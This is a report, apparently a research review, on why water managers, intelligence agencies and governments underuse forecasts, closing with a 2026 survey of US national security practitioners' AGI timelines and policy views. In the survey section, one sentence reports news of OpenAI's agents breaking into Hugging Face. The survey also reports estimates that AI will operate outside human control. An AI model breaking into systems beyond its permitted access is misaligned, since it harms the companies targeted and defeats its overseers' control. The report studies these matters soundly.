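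Seasonal forecasts also did not suit either of the two kinds of decision that managers made most often. Operators decided what to do in the next few hours or days, and planners decided what to build for the next 20 years or more. Planners needed to know long-term climate trends, so a forecast of next season's rainfall was little help to them. The forecasts also covered areas too large for many local decisions. An official in Southern California said that rain could fall in one canyon and miss the next watershed, so he could not use a forecast unless it gave exact locations.

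Even a manager who trusted a forecast might not be free to act on it, because water rights, supply contracts and environmental regulations settled many decisions in advance. At dams that help control floods, the US Army Corps of Engineers prescribes how operators manage the water level. Other agencies and private companies often adopt methods that the Corps has certified, because its endorsement protects them if they later have to justify a decision. Corps officials said it took 10 to 15 years for an innovation to become normal practice.

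Inside the agencies, seasonal forecasts often did not reach anyone with authority. The more senior the interviewee, the less likely they were to know of any current or possible use for them. The few people who used the forecasts were mostly younger technical staff, who might, for example, select past El Niño years to estimate monthly river flows. At one urban water district, a group of modellers was eager to add the forecasts to its models, but managers did not find the models credible and preferred measurements of current conditions.

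A forecast that fitted an existing routine did much better. A Californian emergency agency paid a contractor for weather forecasts that arrived every Friday at 4 p.m., in time to plan weekend staffing, even though its manager doubted they were more accurate than the government forecasts they were based on.

Some people were better off without accurate forecasts. A construction manager at a Californian utility had to take disruptive measures against erosion whenever forecasters predicted a storm, but nobody held him responsible if a storm came without warning.

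Organisations with little power had the opposite interest. In the Pacific Northwest, fish scientists representing Native American interests pushed for models of the Columbia River's flow to include seasonal forecasts. The Corps re-ran its model with the forecasts and revised its position on water levels for the spawning season. This is one of the study's clearest cases of instrumental use, and it happened because people outside the agency wanted a different decision. More often, managers expected a forecast to support a project that was already a priority. One city's emergency planner used a well-publicised forecast to justify buying an automatic sandbagging machine, which the city had not used by the time of the interview.

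### Reliability and the feeling of being at risk

People can be wrong about their own reasons, so interviews alone cannot establish that reliability was an excuse. *Feeling at risk matters* (O'Connor, Yarnal and colleagues, 2005) approached the question statistically, using a survey of managers of community water systems in South Carolina and in the Pennsylvania part of the Susquehanna River basin. *Why Don't Community Water System Managers Use Weather and Climate Forecasts?* (Yarnal, O'Connor and colleagues) reports that the team sent questionnaires to 1,311 systems and received 674 valid replies, 405 from Pennsylvania and 269 from South Carolina.

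Managers who expected the weather to cause problems in the next decade were much more likely to use forecasts than those who expected few problems, and this expectation was the strongest predictor of use. Managers who had dealt with events such as floods in the previous five years usually expected more problems. Managers of larger water systems, and of systems that drew from rivers and lakes, also used forecasts more for some purposes. Managers who considered forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than those who considered them unreliable.

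A single survey cannot show whether awareness of risk leads managers to follow forecasts or following forecasts makes them more aware of risk. But researchers in Colorado saw demand for climate information grow between 2004 and 2009, after a severe drought began there in 2002. *Factors Influencing the Use of Climate Information by Colorado Municipal Water Managers* (Lowrey, Ray and Webb, 2009) attributes the growth to the drought, which made managers recognise that their own supplies could run short.

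The survey result also covers weather and climate forecasts together, so it does not show that people who feel at risk look further ahead. For *The potential use of climate forecasts by community water system managers* (2006), Yarnal, Heasley and colleagues interviewed managers of large systems in Pennsylvania, who were more likely to use forecasts according to the survey. These managers did not use climate forecasts for planning, even in extreme drought, but they could describe circumstances in which they would consider it.

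In Europe, reliability seems to have mattered more. *Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts amongst organisations* (Bruno Soares and Dessai, 2016) draws on 75 interviews in 16 countries, in sectors from energy to tourism. Of the 50 organisations that did not use seasonal forecasts, 14 blamed poor reliability, 10 said the forecasts were not relevant to their work, and 7 did not know what was available. A few preferred historical records or mentioned the cost. One planned about a year and a half ahead, so a forecast that arrived two months before the season was far too late.

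European users had better grounds than many American users for complaining that seasonal forecasts were unreliable, because El Niño has less influence on Europe's weather and forecasts there have been less skilful. One interviewee in the energy sector used seasonal forecasts for two clients in tropical countries, where the forecasts had some predictive power. Institutional barriers alone would not explain why the same organisation used forecasts for one region and not for another.

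The American survey and the European interviews are compatible because they measured different things. O'Connor and colleagues compared managers' opinions about reliability, which may have had little to do with how the forecasts performed. Bruno Soares and Dessai also recorded opinions, but in a region where forecast skill was low. Even among the 25 European organisations that used seasonal forecasts, five said that poor reliability prevented them from using the forecasts more effectively, for example by including them in automated models.

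Many managers may also have been right not to use the forecasts. In *The value of seasonal climate forecasts and why water managers don't use*, Watkins and Wei (2008) built a simple economic model of water management and found that a forecast may need surprisingly high skill before it improves enough on operating rules based on the historical climate. They argue that in many places seasonal forecasts are not reliable enough to justify changing policy.

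This makes some of the institutional reasons for not using forecasts look more sensible. A large reservoir reduces the loss that a forecast could prevent, so an agency that has already paid for one has less reason to use the forecast. Rayner and colleagues doubt that more use would have made society better off. An agency that relies on forecasts to run its system more efficiently keeps a smaller margin for droughts and floods, and one bad year could wipe out the savings. An organisation that doesn't use forecasts is therefore not necessarily failing, and removing a barrier might increase use without improving decisions.

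### Who used seasonal forecasts

Bruno Soares and Dessai found that one in three of the European organisations they interviewed used seasonal forecasts. Of the 25 that did, eight were in energy and six in water. None of the tourism or forestry organisations used them. The true share across Europe is probably lower than one in three, because about half of the interviewees belonged to the consortium of a project on making such forecasts usable.

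Nine of the users were large private companies with their own experts and several suppliers of weather and climate information. One energy company had recruited a specialist more than ten years earlier to find out whether seasonal forecasts contained anything useful. The company's interviewee said it could not ignore the forecasts because others in the sector looked at them. Another nine users were mainly government organisations, many of which received the forecasts through existing agreements with the national weather service. Four more had looser contact with forecasters and usually got the forecasts from a website, as an additional source of information.

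The factor users most commonly shared was an ongoing relationship with the forecasters. Expertise and money also mattered, particularly to companies that coped with unreliable forecasts by comparing several suppliers. If the suppliers disagreed, the company learned how uncertain the outlook was.

Some organisations used the forecasts without basing decisions on them. Twelve of the 25 organisations kept the forecasts in the back of their minds, which is at most conceptual use, and one of their interviewees said "we can't use it for a professional decision". The other 13 used them to help plan maintenance, emergencies or outside contracts, or were trying to integrate them into their operations. A roads organisation, for instance, used them in managing its contractors, to avoid resurfacing during heavy rain. Only one organisation was putting seasonal forecasts into an operational model.

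Some forecasters have made their forecasts more likely to be used by translating them into terms that already matter to the user. Yarnal and colleagues worked with South Carolina's water managers to turn national climate forecasts into the probability of reaching the drought levels at which water restrictions begin. They argue that a possible drought watch in a manager's own state will interest the manager, even if a map of below-normal rainfall does not. *The Value Add of Tailored Seasonal Forecast Information for Industry Decision Making* reports, from case studies in energy and water, that providers can make seasonal forecasts more useful by offering them as an extension of the weather forecasts that clients already use.

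### The same users at four lead times

If that is right, people who are comfortable with weekly forecasts might gradually start to use longer ones. The best evidence comes from Rayner's *Rhythms of Prediction in South Australian Water Resource Management*. Between November 2013 and February 2014, he interviewed just over 70 people, including irrigators, river operators, regulators, city managers and forecasters, about information on four timescales.

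| Information | Decisions it informed | How people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time data and same-day forecasts | Drip irrigation, flash floods, drinking-water quality | Directly, often through mobile phones |
| Forecasts up to 7 days | Pumping, river releases, crop spraying, protecting vines from heat | Directly, in all sectors |
| Three-month outlooks | Few specific decisions | Mostly as background |
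| Projections over decades | Water infrastructure, regional adaptation plans | Mostly indirectly, as a general trend |

SA Water, the state's main water company, uses the official seven-day forecast in its routine operations. Its model searches the historical record for weeks similar to the one forecast, then uses what followed them to estimate water supply and demand for a fortnight. The company combines this estimate with electricity prices, which can reach 13,000 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, to schedule its pumps for the next 48 hours.

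Seasonal outlooks had a smaller role. Operators of the Murray River, which supplies much of the state's water, called them one of their "primary background tools" but did not use them quantitatively. The state's own river operators used them more directly and thought the outlooks were improving. In general, people wanted accurate weather forecasts for ten days or slightly longer and were less interested in better 90-day forecasts.

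Rayner's interviews show that frequent use of weekly forecasts was not enough to make people rely on seasonal ones. People used the forecasts that matched the decisions they had to make, so use did not fall steadily as lead time increased. Local flood and storm-water officials followed weather forecasts closely and cited long-term climate forecasts to justify infrastructure, but had little use for the seasonal outlooks in between. SA Water used climate projections to plan infrastructure for 2030 to 2070, though it avoided projections for 2100. Rayner did not test statistically whether using one kind of forecast made a person more likely to use another, and there seems to be no published test among water managers.

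Better short-term information reduced the need for seasonal forecasts. A long drought had persuaded many farmers to install drip irrigation, which they controlled with live measurements of soil moisture. The state had also made it possible to buy and sell water separately from land, so a grape grower in a dry year could buy water from somebody who needed it less. The grape grower had to keep the vines alive whatever the seasonal outlook was, but a grain farmer could respond to a dry outlook by selling the water instead of planting. A seasonal forecast was therefore potentially much more useful to the grain farmer, who decided once a season whether to plant.

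Some of the same obstacles limited the use of climate projections covering decades. Almost none of the city managers and agricultural users had used them directly, although few doubted that the climate was changing. Irrigators considered commodity prices and the exchange rate more important to their plans. Others expected to adjust when the legally required water plans came up for revision every ten years. At one workshop, scientists presented their local climate projections for two hours before taking any questions, and the officials in the audience then struggled to name a use for the projections.

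A state climate adaptation programme had more success by starting with the decisions. Its staff listed when each region would have to replace or build infrastructure, then examined which options would cope best with a warmer and drier climate. They used only broad trends for the next 50 to 70 years. A senior official in the programme's lead department said "there's very few decisions that need very good climate information".

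The same pattern appeared when the American researchers returned to the Pacific Northwest more than 15 years after their first interviews. *Are forecasts still for wimps?* (Lach and Rayner, 2017) found that managers now relied on live monitoring and forecasts for the next three to five days. Technically trained staff used regional versions of global climate models to plan infrastructure. Managers still used seasonal forecasts mostly as context. In the first study, Rayner and colleagues had estimated that it would take at least 15 years to build seasonal forecasts into the agencies' models, so progress was slow even by that standard.

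Organisations can plan years ahead without using long-range forecasts. Grainger, Dessai and colleagues (2025), in *Climate risk concerns and management among European organisations*, surveyed organisations, most of which had a longest planning horizon of one to five years for important decisions. The respondents used weather forecasts most, followed by observations of past and present conditions, then forecasts for the coming weeks and season. Only a small proportion used anything longer.

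### From water to AI

Officials responsible for AI policy probably face a similar risk of blame. Heavy spending to prepare for AGI in 2030 is easy to criticise if AGI doesn't arrive, whereas a regulator who didn't prepare will be in the same position as most of their colleagues even if it does. Officials may therefore demand more proof for an AI timeline than for the assumptions in their ordinary budgets. A widely publicised warning could reverse their incentives, as the 1997 El Niño did for emergency managers, but they would be responding to public concern as much as to the forecast.

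A seasonal forecast looks only a few months ahead, so it is much closer to a test report than to an AI timeline. Managers' reluctance to use it shows that forecasts can go unused even when their lead times are far shorter than ten years. Climate projections are a better comparison for AI timelines, and water agencies used those mainly when they had to build things that would last for decades. A ministry planning power stations or changes to the school system makes more decisions with effects that last for decades than an office that evaluates new models every few months, so it may find a ten-year AI forecast more useful even though AI is not its main business.

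The South Australian planners could use a rough trend because they broadly agreed on its direction and knew when their infrastructure would need replacing. AI forecasters also mostly expect more capable systems, but they disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. A rough trend may be enough to justify training more evaluators, but it is less useful for deciding whether work must start now on a law that takes three years to prepare.

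Climate forecasters can check their methods against decades of observations, but most of the American managers knew nothing about the results. A better track record for AI forecasts would therefore not guarantee that officials used them. The finding that judged reliability did not predict use is little reassurance to AI forecasters, because it concerned forecasts whose reliability could be measured. Nobody can yet measure the reliability of AGI forecasts, and the European interviews suggest that low forecast skill limits use even in organisations with good experts and close links to forecasters.

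Water managers' sense of risk came largely from floods and droughts they had experienced. No official has experienced the arrival of AGI, so officials' sense of AI risk is more likely to come from incidents involving current systems. Drought led managers in Colorado to seek out climate information, but the managers in Pennsylvania did not plan with climate forecasts even in extreme drought. It is therefore hard to predict whether an AI incident would increase officials' interest in long-range forecasts or only lead them to pay for better monitoring.

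The biggest difference is that water managers cannot change the weather, whereas governments and AI developers affect how fast AI advances. A forecast of AGI is therefore partly a forecast of their decisions. Developers may also have more reason to want forecasts to stay uncertain than the construction manager in California had, because forecasts of dangerous capabilities could lead to new rules if people accepted them. He could only hope that the forecasts stayed poor, but developers can withhold data needed to improve AI forecasts.

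## Why forecasting programmes inside governments are seldom used

Water managers had at least one good reason not to rely on seasonal climate forecasts, which were only modestly accurate. American intelligence agencies had less excuse for hardly using two systems they paid for during the 2010s, which often forecast world events more accurately than traditional intelligence analysis. Very long lead times cannot explain why the agencies used them so little, because the outcomes were known soon enough for researchers to score the forecasts.

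### The US intelligence community's crowd forecasts

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes both systems. One was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on the government's classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For example, if a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of a test at about 60 per cent. The intelligence community's market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it.

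The other system came from a competition that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, ran from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers looked for the best way to combine prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, put them into teams, and gave more weight to the superforecasters' predictions.

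One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, or at most one report for every 9,500 forecasts. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include prediction-poll results in a finished report, although the agencies used the Good Judgment Project's material to train analysts. The market also never had a permanent home. The National Intelligence Council took it over but later handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

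Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the two programmes, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. For each person, they recorded which of five possible explanations from earlier research the answers supported.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts' careers do not benefit from using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
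| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers do not see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about value | 48% | Analysts and decision-makers do not know the forecasts' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust methods they do not know |

The market treated a junior analyst's view the same as a senior analyst's, which threatened people whose influence rested on their reputation as experts. It also created a record of who had been wrong. One interviewee thought this would worry mid-level officials. If so, they had much the same reason to avoid forecasts as the water managers who feared being blamed for anything new.

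Another interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 per cent. That is true unless the threshold for acting lies between those numbers, but an official who has never worked out a threshold cannot tell whether it does. Others complained that the probabilities came without reasons. Some analysts knew very little about the market, including one who had thought it was a pastime for colleagues who did not have enough work.

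Samotin and colleagues consider senior officials' lack of interest the most fundamental obstacle, because analysts would have a reason to use the forecasts if important readers asked for them. Many interviewees wanted a high-ranking champion, preferably one who controlled a budget. One suggested putting some of the forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, so that other offices would copy the practice.

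The percentages for the top three obstacles represent 15, 14 and 12 people, so the differences are too small to show which obstacle matters most. The researchers also had to infer many of the obstacles from the remedies people proposed, because the key question was about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes. The low figure for transparency may be misleading, because most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method when the researchers asked what information should accompany a forecast in a report.

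Sixty per cent of interviewees thought agencies should require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, but opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. Eight interviewees wanted the National Intelligence Council to run a future programme, although it had given up the last one.

The British government started a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. By February 2023 the tournament had about 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023). INFER, an American programme, had just agreed to compare forecasts with Cosmic Bazaar on science and technology. But having many forecasters doesn't show that anyone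 uses the results, since the American market had more than twice as many and was still seldom used.

### Forecasters who went to the officials

Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, tried to avoid these problems by talking to officials before making any forecasts. *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* describes a tournament that the think tank ran with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Czech Priorities worked with 16 partners, mostly ministries and other public bodies, and produced 54 questions on subjects such as the demand for teachers, the end of the Covid-19 pandemic and the supply of forensic experts.

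Staff at Czech Priorities met each partner several times to learn what it needed, then helped it write two to four questions. Forecasters discussed these for three weeks, and the partner received a report with their combined predictions and reasons. Czech Priorities also held follow-up meetings to plan how the partner would use the results, and sometimes drafted emails that officials could forward to colleagues.

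A handful of the 16 partners acted on the reports. One report, on debt enforcement, came while the government was redesigning debt relief under heavy lobbying. Slovakia's finance ministry asked for the probabilities of extreme outcomes for the European economy, to check its own judgements. Other partners said they had included the forecasts in their policy work, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it. Even for the partners that acted, there is no record of what officials would otherwise have done, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasts changed their decisions or only made them more confident.

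Czech Priorities' best example is from before the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the organisation's forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic, and it turned the forecast into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people. Widely circulated estimates were in the tens of thousands by the end of the year, but more than 430,000 refugees came. Czech Priorities and the research group PAQ Research used the scenarios to study how the country could integrate the refugees, and several ministries used the study to design housing, education and employment programmes.

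This is probably a case of instrumental use, because a ministry that expected 50,000 people would have planned much smaller programmes. But the account comes from the forecasters, and nobody has published the ministries' earlier plans. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because the ministries had to act within months and received the forecast as part of a study about what to do.

Czech Priorities concludes that forecasts should feed into analysis that is already under way. Partners who chose a topic because it seemed generally useful, or because a forecast might support their argument, usually did not act on the result. Its approach also takes a lot of work, and officials who spend hours helping to write questions and then cannot use the answers may lose interest in forecasting altogether.

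### Accurate answers to the wrong questions

Some forecasters think better marketing would not have saved the American programmes. Michael Story worked on the Good Judgment Project and is now at the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts for decision-makers. He argues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* (posted as mwstory) that blaming bureaucracy and ignorance is convenient for forecasters. Leaders eager to start a market or tournament in their own organisation often come to him, and he nearly always advises them not to.

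His main objection is that a tournament needs questions with indisputable answers, or the players will not consider it fair. One question might be whether, before a certain date, North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles. But an official wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. These two kinds of question overlap only a little, and making a question fairer for the players often makes it less useful to the official. A system limited to set questions also cannot warn anyone about a danger they have not thought of.

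Story adds that such projects usually cost at least six figures and that few people enjoy forecasting. A company with 100,000 employees needs only the 100 or so who are most interested, but a small office may not find enough. Keeping forecasters is also difficult. In the Czech tournament, weekly participation fell from about 160 people to about 40 in six months, even though they had volunteered.

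Story does think tournaments are good at identifying skilled forecasters. Organisations can ask these people for advice in a more useful form. He says that during the Covid-19 pandemic, most of his fellow superforecasters' useful insights appeared in private briefings, group chats and social media posts rather than on forecasting platforms. The Swift Centre offers briefings by such forecasters, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the Czech refugee study supports it.

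Critics who have worked in government add that senior officials often don't know which risks to examine, so they need help choosing questions before probabilities are useful to them. Researchers have begun to accept much of this criticism. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told a conference in June 2026 that forecasters should start with the questions policymakers care about, not with the academic literature (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

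Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, doubts that forecasts made outside government will change officials' minds, since officials can pick the ones they agree with. He suggests asking forecasters how likely each policy option is to succeed, which resembles RAND's advice to make forecasts conditional on choices. This would bring forecasts much closer to the decision, but he expects officials to resist it as interference with their authority.

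*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that funders were right to try a few grants in case forecasting had a very large benefit, but should stop because that benefit never appeared. When the funding platform Manifund announced an essay prize on how to turn forecasts into better decisions, it conceded that forecasts did not seem to be improving decisions.

### How much better the forecasters were

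Defenders of forecasting have had to give up one of their best-known claims, that amateur superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin for the Institute for Progress, traced the claim to an unpublished study that gave more weight to amateurs with good records but weighted analysts by their confidence. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' advantage was about 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

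The analysts in that study were themselves forecasting in a market, so the correction does not affect the separate finding that the intelligence market beat traditional written reports. It suggests that the agencies could have gained much of the benefit by asking their own analysts for probabilities and combining the answers, without recruiting outsiders.

How well forecasters do compared with experts also depends on the subject. On 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters were 3 per cent better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. American intelligence agencies warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine from December 2021, but Metaculus forecasters did not put the chance above 50 per cent until mid-February 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, so an AI agency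 that relied on superforecasters alone would have been less prepared than one that had asked experts.

Leech and Yagudin, who both do forecasting work, still think officials should use forecasters. An official can check a forecaster's record much more easily than an expert's, so may be choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert. Forecasters also have more time than experts to answer many questions. Probabilities also reveal disagreements that ordinary language hides. Tetlock told the Harvard conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance, so two officials may agree with the phrase but have very different probabilities in mind.

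These advantages do not require great accuracy. Leech and Yagudin accept that the reasons behind a forecast may be more useful to an official than the number. RAND and Metaculus ran a contest with prizes for both accuracy and comments identifying what could drive future events.

Defenders also say that much of forecasting's influence never becomes public. This is plausible, especially in national security, but outsiders cannot check it. Secrecy also does not explain why the two American programmes appear little used, because people with inside knowledge told Samotin and colleagues that there was hardly any use.

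### Turning AI forecasts into advice for ministers

In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched a competition to turn AI forecasts into the kind of paper a minister receives. Entrants chose one of five forecasts. The forecasts covered the autonomy of AI systems, job losses in British finance and IT, a crash in AI investment, autonomous weapons and biological threats. Entrants wrote a few pages for a Secretary of State, a senior British minister, in which they set out up to three options with their costs and risks and recommended one. They could disagree with the forecast if they explained why.

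According to the Swift Centre, an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The competition's organiser thinks most work on AI safety policy only identifies problems or draws attention to them, leaving officials to work out what the government could do. A finished paper with options saves them that work and prevents misunderstandings when an idea passes between teams.

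The competition received 29 entries. The organiser singled out papers on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and on British policy for autonomous weapons, among others. The judges had experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy. The Swift Centre planned to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers, but it has not reported any government decision that changed as a result.

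The entries show that people can turn AI forecasts into specific options, which no one attempted with the American market. They do not show that the forecasts improved the advice, because no comparison group wrote papers on the same subjects without the forecasts. An unrequested paper may also go unread, even if it suits a minister's timetable. In the refugee case, by contrast, the ministries already needed an answer.

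### What changes when forecasts look further ahead

Many of the obstacles have little to do with how far ahead the forecasts look. Even if all the American prediction market's questions had been about the following week, it would still have lacked a permanent institutional home and produced probabilities without reasons.

Other problems get worse as the lead time grows, especially the lack of a track record. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that nothing makes a tool popular like showing that it works. Another recommended short-term questions so that analysts could see results quickly, but a forecast about 2035 cannot give them quick results. Forecasters lose interest too. Czech Priorities thinks people left its tournament partly because it could not score some of the long-term questions in time to reward accuracy.

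Czech officials were keen to ask about the distant future. One of the project's organisers said that without very active management, almost all of their partners' questions would have been long-term. The organiser thought officials had less incentive to act on such forecasts than on information about the near future. That may be partly why distant questions appealed to them, since asking about 2035 doesn't commit an official to doing anything this year. The organiser's account is the most direct evidence on lead time from any of these programmes, but it is one person's impression, and the project did not compare how often partners used short-term and long-term forecasts. The Swift Centre similarly limited its questions to the next 18 to 24 months to keep them relevant to decisions.

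Short terms of office could, in theory, make ministers much less willing to act on long-range forecasts. For the AI agency that can spend 20 on a testing team to prevent a loss of 200, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of the dangerous capability arriving is above 10 per cent. Suppose the minister in charge cares only about losses that occur while in office, and has a one in four chance of still being there when the capability arrives. The minister then counts the loss as 50, and the threshold rises to 20/50, or 40 per cent. If the capability could arrive next month, the minister will almost certainly still be in office, and the threshold stays close to 10 per cent. Annual budgets could have a similar effect, because the team's cost falls in this year's budget and any savings appear in a later one.

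No known study has tested whether terms of office or budget cycles have this effect on the use of forecasts, and none of Samotin and colleagues' five explanations concerned lead time. Their median interviewee had worked in government for 12 years, long enough to see the outcome of a ten-year forecast, though probably not in the same job. A long-range forecast may even be safer for an analyst who worries about being proved wrong, because the analyst will probably have changed jobs before anyone can score it.

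The evidence that urgent work crowds out careful analysis is somewhat better. The Institute for Government's *Rapid policy making* (2025), which draws on a survey of 135 British policy officials and 32 interviews, examines issues that need a fast response but are not true emergencies. The pressure often comes from the media, a public outcry or a minister who wants something to announce, and it can force officials to skip the basic steps of good policy making. The study was not about forecasts, but officials who skip basic analysis to meet an urgent deadline are unlikely to make time for a forecast about the next decade unless a minister asks for it.

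## What officials and executives expect of AI, and what they do about it

Officials can form expectations about AI without a forecasting programme, by using AI tools, attending briefings and following the news. Many have their own idea of when AGI will arrive. Such long-range expectations could influence government decisions even where officials don't read formal forecasts. Researchers have surveyed officials and executives about what they expect from AI, but have less often asked whether those expectations changed what they did.

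### When national security practitioners expect AGI

*AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in American national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues ran the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87 per cent had served in the US government, typically for about ten years.

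The survey asked when "AGI-like" systems would emerge, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2032, with 63 per cent of respondents giving that year or earlier and 80 per cent giving 2035 or earlier. The median year for a 90 per cent chance was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey.

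Eighty per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2035, which is a much weaker claim than an 80 per cent chance of AGI by then. The median year respondents gave for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, but 20 said it would never happen.

These dates are much earlier than 2050, the date the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at about the same time, although those experts used a more demanding definition of AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. But the forecasts they use for comparison, from the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, both give early dates.

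Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10 per cent chance of AGI than for a 50 per cent chance. Some were probably slips on an unfamiliar form, but officials need to be comfortable with this kind of probability to compare a forecast with a threshold for acting.

The survey also asked for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The press release misreported this as 33 per cent of respondents expecting it to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey's lead author told the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but at least half of them put the chance at a third or less.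 An official who read only these summaries would think the respondents were much more certain than they were.

The respondents are unlikely to be typical officials. The Institute recruited people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, sent 350 invitations, and offered $150 to everyone who completed the survey. Ninety-three per cent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

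The median of 2032 is therefore weak evidence of what most officials expect. It does show that some people in and around the American government, including very senior ones, take early timelines seriously, so if agencies are not acting on such timelines, the reason is not a complete lack of awareness.

Many respondents had also revised their predictions in the previous few months, according to the press release. The survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

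### What the practitioners want done

The survey's policy questions asked what the United States should do, not what respondents or their agencies had done. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report these answers:

| Policy question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Speed of AI development or safety | 38% balanced, 32% towards safety, 29% towards speed |
| Kind of AI to prioritise | 28% general-purpose with low autonomy, 28% narrow with high autonomy, 22% narrow with low autonomy, 10% general-purpose with high autonomy |
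| Arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% in favour, 10% against, 17% uncertain |
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96% said humans must make them |

Respondents considered model testing the most effective protection against catastrophic risks. The report gives the share who rated it four or five out of five as 79 per cent in one place and 74 per cent in another. International coordination came last, at 44 per cent, so at least some people who wanted arms control agreements did not expect much from coordination between states.

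Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could support these policies, such as human control of nuclear weapons or more testing, as strongly as someone who expects it in 2030. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report whether people with early and late timelines wanted different policies, so the results cannot show whether timelines influenced the answers. A few respondents thought timelines should not matter. One wrote that improving national security capabilities "can proceed independent of any judgment about likelihood of AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

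Officials could also have started on the recommendations from the launch event immediately, whether they expected AGI in 2032 or 2050. According to Mauro, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wanted to give water companies and other poorly funded organisations access to AI tools for cyber defence. He also wanted American officials to raise AI in talks with China planned for three weeks later, and somebody to work out what the government could do under its existing executive powers.

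### The gap between judgement and action

In a foreword to the survey report, the Institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan argue that the respondents have largely reached the right conclusions but their institutions have not acted on them. They say this gap underlies all the other findings.

When the survey asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent of respondents chose speed of response, 48 per cent chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 per cent chose coordination between government and business. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one person wrote. Others complained that the government had too few technical experts to judge AI companies' claims and no independent way to test the companies' systems, and that no procedure existed for turning a warning about loss of control into a decision.

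A late warning is much less useful to an agency with no agreed procedure for responding, because the agency will lose some of its lead time working out who should act. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. If the sceptics are right, an agency that waits for a warning may never get one.

The survey's most widely publicised result was that 61 per cent of those who gave definite answers put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as one that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. This question comes closest to the cost-loss rule because it compares a probability with a limit. Only 56 people gave definite answers for both the risk and their limit, so the 61 per cent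 represents about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Some of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, and only 45 per cent of the 56 put the risk clearly above their limit. About a quarter of those asked for a limit were too uncertain to name one.

The survey's evidence for the gap is respondents' opinions of their agencies and colleagues, not a measure of what institutions had done. AI specialists probably tend to see others as slow to act.

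Some apparent inaction may be disagreement. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, in which an AI's aims do not fully match its users'. Officials who follow that strategy may also expect rapid progress, but they have drawn a different conclusion from it.

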